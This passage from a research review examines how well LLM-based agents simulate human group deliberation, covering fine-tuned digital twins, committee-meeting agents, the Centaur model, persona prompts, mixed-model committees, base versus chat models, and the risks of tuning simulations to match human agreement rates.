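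The fine-tuned twins still predicted individual changes poorly. For private opinions on new topics, fine-tuning reduced the average error in the predicted change from 1.79 to 0.99 points for Llama, from 1.38 to 1.18 for Qwen and from 1.43 to 1.25 for Mistral. If a person moved from 2 to 3, a twin with an error of one point would have stayed at 2 or gone to 4. The twins also matched individual groups much less closely than they matched the average across groups. On new groups, the fine-tuned Llama twins' average convergence in private opinions differed from the human average by only 0.03, but the typical error for a single group was 0.56. Some groups of twins converged too much and others too little, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average.

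The researchers also tried the DeGroot model, a classic formula in which each opinion moves a fixed fraction of the way towards a partner's. When they fitted it to the human discussions, that fraction was about 14% per round for public opinions and 8% for private ones. The formula predicted how much each group would converge well, but it can't generate messages.

### Learning from real committees

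The participants in *DEBATE* were strangers who had no decision to make together. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) fine-tuned three large open models on Zoom recordings of a school board in Virginia, a district council in New Zealand and an appeals court in Washington, DC. Each agent learned to speak like one real participant.

Fine-tuning made the simulated meetings more lifelike. Merrill and Srivastava trained a separate classifier to recognise each person's speech. The classifiers accepted 51% to 61% of the fine-tuned agents' statements as genuine, compared with 26% to 38% for agents that had only a prompt. The share of meetings in which agents attempted a vote when one was due rose from 9–17% to 30–55%. When crowdworkers saw a real and a simulated excerpt side by side, they identified the real one 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

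But Merrill and Srivastava did not test whether the agents reached the decisions that the real bodies reached. Fine-tuning also did not reliably make agents vote in line with what they had said. In one version, this consistency fell from 93% to 74% for Llama, and in another it rose from 31% to 58% for Qwen. The agents could see only the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting, or roughly 750 words, while the average school board transcript has more than 18,000. An argument from early in the meeting could hardly influence a later vote unless somebody repeated it.

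### Models trained on human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model on people's choices instead of their conversations. They made the model, Centaur, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. For participants who were not in the training data, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice they made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models.

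Centaur also did well in a test that, like a full simulation, fed the model's own choices back to it. One of the tasks distinguishes people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was recently rewarded. Centaur's runs included both types and mixtures of the two, as human participants did. The simulated prisoner's dilemma lacked this kind of variety between individuals.

Critics object that predicting behaviour well does not explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanism and would probably fit any data with regular patterns. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur matches the human pattern on the planning task although it has no explicit planning mechanism.

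Centaur also predicted behaviour in experiments that differed from those it was trained on. It did better than the original Llama on a familiar task with a new story, and on logic problems, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. These results don't show how Centaur makes its predictions, but they make it unlikely that it simply memorised particular experiments.

Researchers could test a committee simulation similarly by training a model on meetings where members speak in random order, then checking whether it predicts what happens when the chair always speaks first. Centaur's published tests don't cover anything like this, because they concern individual choices rather than group discussions.

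### More detailed prompts

Changing a prompt is easier than training a model, and one way to add variety is to describe each member in more detail. Jang and colleagues tested this on eight policy questions from two Korean surveys. Without a persona, the share of GPT-6 Sol's answers that favoured a position differed from the share of people who did by an average of 41 percentage points. Adding each person's basic demographic details reduced the gap to 30 points, but when a full life story was added as well, the gap was 31.

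The personas also made agents from the same background too similar. Two agents of the same sex and of similar age, education and region gave the same first and second choices on the original questionnaire 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people with matching backgrounds. The agents did not reliably reproduce differences between backgrounds either. When one demographic group in the survey was more favourable to a position than another, the agents matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

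Reminding agents of their starting opinions reduces convergence, as did Shao's instruction to defend an assigned answer. In *DEBATE*, removing the first private opinion and first post from GPT-4o-mini's prompt roughly doubled its convergence, from −0.28 to −0.57 in public and from −0.32 to −0.59 in private. But reminders can also stop nearly all agents from changing their opinions, and this is hard to notice in a transcript. Jang and colleagues had two other language models grade the simulated discussions. Groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on reasoning, respect and responsiveness as groups in which 47% of the agents changed sides.

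### A different model for each member

Copies of one model tend to respond alike, so another remedy is to mix models. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) ran 120 simulated deliberations on two questions: how to balance child safety with keeping families together, and how to make city housing affordable. In each run, three agents each argued for one option, then seven evaluators read the whole debate and ranked the options. Each evaluator had a priority, such as security, efficiency or simplicity. For each question, all the agents used Mistral-7B in 25 runs, and the seven evaluators used seven different small models in the other 35.

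Mixing the models reduced the average number of evaluators, out of seven, who backed the most popular first choice from 5.6 to 4.5 for child welfare and from 4.5 to 3.4 for housing. On an index that scores seven matching votes as 100% and a 3–2–2 split as 14.3%, agreement fell from 70.9% to 46.1% for child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% for housing.

The effect of mixing models on the committee's decision depended on the question. The same child welfare option won all 25 runs with single-model committees and 32 of the 35 with mixed ones. On housing, single-model committees chose public housing in 23 of 25 runs. Mixed committees chose rent control in 15 of 35 runs, public housing in 12 and deregulation in 3, and tied in 5.

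Variety may not be the only reason for these differences. Sela tested single-model committees only with Mistral-7B, so some of the agreement could reflect that model's tendencies. The mixed version also used different models for the agents who argued for the options, so its evaluators read different debates from those in the single-model version. Sela also assigned models to roles partly by how often their answers already used suitable words, such as "stability" for security. Running a single-model committee on each of the seven models would give a fairer baseline.

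The evaluators never saw one another's rankings, so the experiment measures the variety of independent votes, not resistance to influence. Earlier versions suggest that this variety might disappear if the evaluators discussed their rankings. When Sela showed evaluators their colleagues' criticisms, they tended to switch to whichever option nobody had criticised. Even one opposing argument could change their vote. When they only reread their own reasoning, no votes changed in ten runs.

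Sela also asked a stronger model to score how faithfully each evaluator had reasoned from its priority, and gave more weight to those that scored higher. This reduced agreement on child welfare to 40.8%. But better role-playing can also produce less disagreement, as it did on housing, where agreement rose to 26.6% because the evaluators with the two highest-scoring priorities usually favoured deregulation.

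No people judged the same debates, so it is unclear whether the mixed committees were closer to a human panel. Three of the evaluators prioritized security but behaved quite differently, presumably because they ran on different models. Two security-minded people might also disagree, but they would do so because of their experience or their beliefs about the risks.

In the nuclear power study by Jang and colleagues, a mix of models could have matched people by accident. Before any discussion, support for finishing the two reactors ranged from 29% to 89% across the six models, compared with 57% in the real panel. Mixing the models in equal numbers would have given about 55%, close to the panel's figure. But an agent's opinion would then have depended heavily on which model it ran on, which has nothing to do with the person it represents.

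Models also differ in how readily they conform. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), conformity rates ranged from 64% for GPT-4o-mini to 92% for Llama 3.3 70B, with no clear relation to model capability. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that Qwen2.5 agents kept their opinions more firmly than others. In a committee that mixes models, the most influential member may simply be the one whose model is least likely to change its opinion. Researchers can check this by swapping the models between roles and rerunning the meeting.

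### Base models and chat models

Some of the missing variety may exist in base models and disappear during post-training. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares three base models with their chat versions on 59 economic questions from a US survey, using two separate tasks. In *emulation*, the model answers many times as an individual respondent, and the researchers add up the answers. In *estimation*, they ask the model directly what share of people would choose each option.

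The base models were better at emulation in every comparison. For Qwen3-14B, about 26% of the base model's answers would have to change to match the human distribution, compared with 46% of the chat model's. The chat models were generally better at estimation, so a chat model can estimate fairly well how divided people are and still give much the same answer each time it plays one of them.

Randomness could explain part of the base models' advantage. If the answers were spread evenly across all the options, about 27% would still have to move, so on this measure the base models did little better than guessing. But guessing would not reproduce the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans. The base models showed these differences at about 70% of their real size, while the chat models showed them at about twice their real size. A chat model playing a hawk or a dove might exaggerate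 in the same way.

The other evidence is more limited. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that the base version of a small Qwen model imitated chatbot users slightly better than the chat version, but tested only one pair of models on one task. *OdysSim* (2026) starts from a base model to simulate human behaviour, on the grounds that post-training makes models agreeable and too similar to one another.

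None of these comparisons involved a group discussion. Base models conformed more in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, so a committee of them might start with more human-like variety and lose it faster. Developers also don't release the base versions of their most capable models, so researchers cannot check whether the same pattern holds in those models.

### Tuning a simulation to the human rate of agreement

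A researcher could adjust the settings of almost any of these methods until simulated groups agree exactly as often as human ones. Kazinnik and Sinclair chose their dissent threshold this way. Such a match does not show whether the agents agree for the same reasons as people.

Suppose real committees of five reach full consensus half the time. Before the discussion, each member independently has a 60% chance of favouring a hold and a 40% chance of favouring a raise. Without discussion, all five would agree in only about 9% of committees (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). A researcher adjusts the prompts until the simulated committees also agree half the time, but these agents ignore one another, and each votes to hold with a probability of 87% (0.87⁵ ≈ 50%). The simulation would therefore predict that consensus stays at 50% if members vote without meeting, when it would really fall to about 9%.

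Comparing the first votes would reveal the flaw in this simulation. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) similarly recommends checking the variety of agents' behaviour as well as its average. But a researcher can also tune agents to match these measures, and a measure used for tuning is no longer an independent test.

This objection applies less to the fine-tuning in *DEBATE*. The researchers trained their models to predict messages, not to reach a certain rate of agreement, so the lower convergence was a by-product. Lower convergence would be weaker evidence if developers began to choose models for it.

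Changing how the group works, for example by making the vote secret, would be a stronger test. But this usually requires new experiments with people, because most records of human discussions, including those in *DEBATE*, cover only one way of organising the group.
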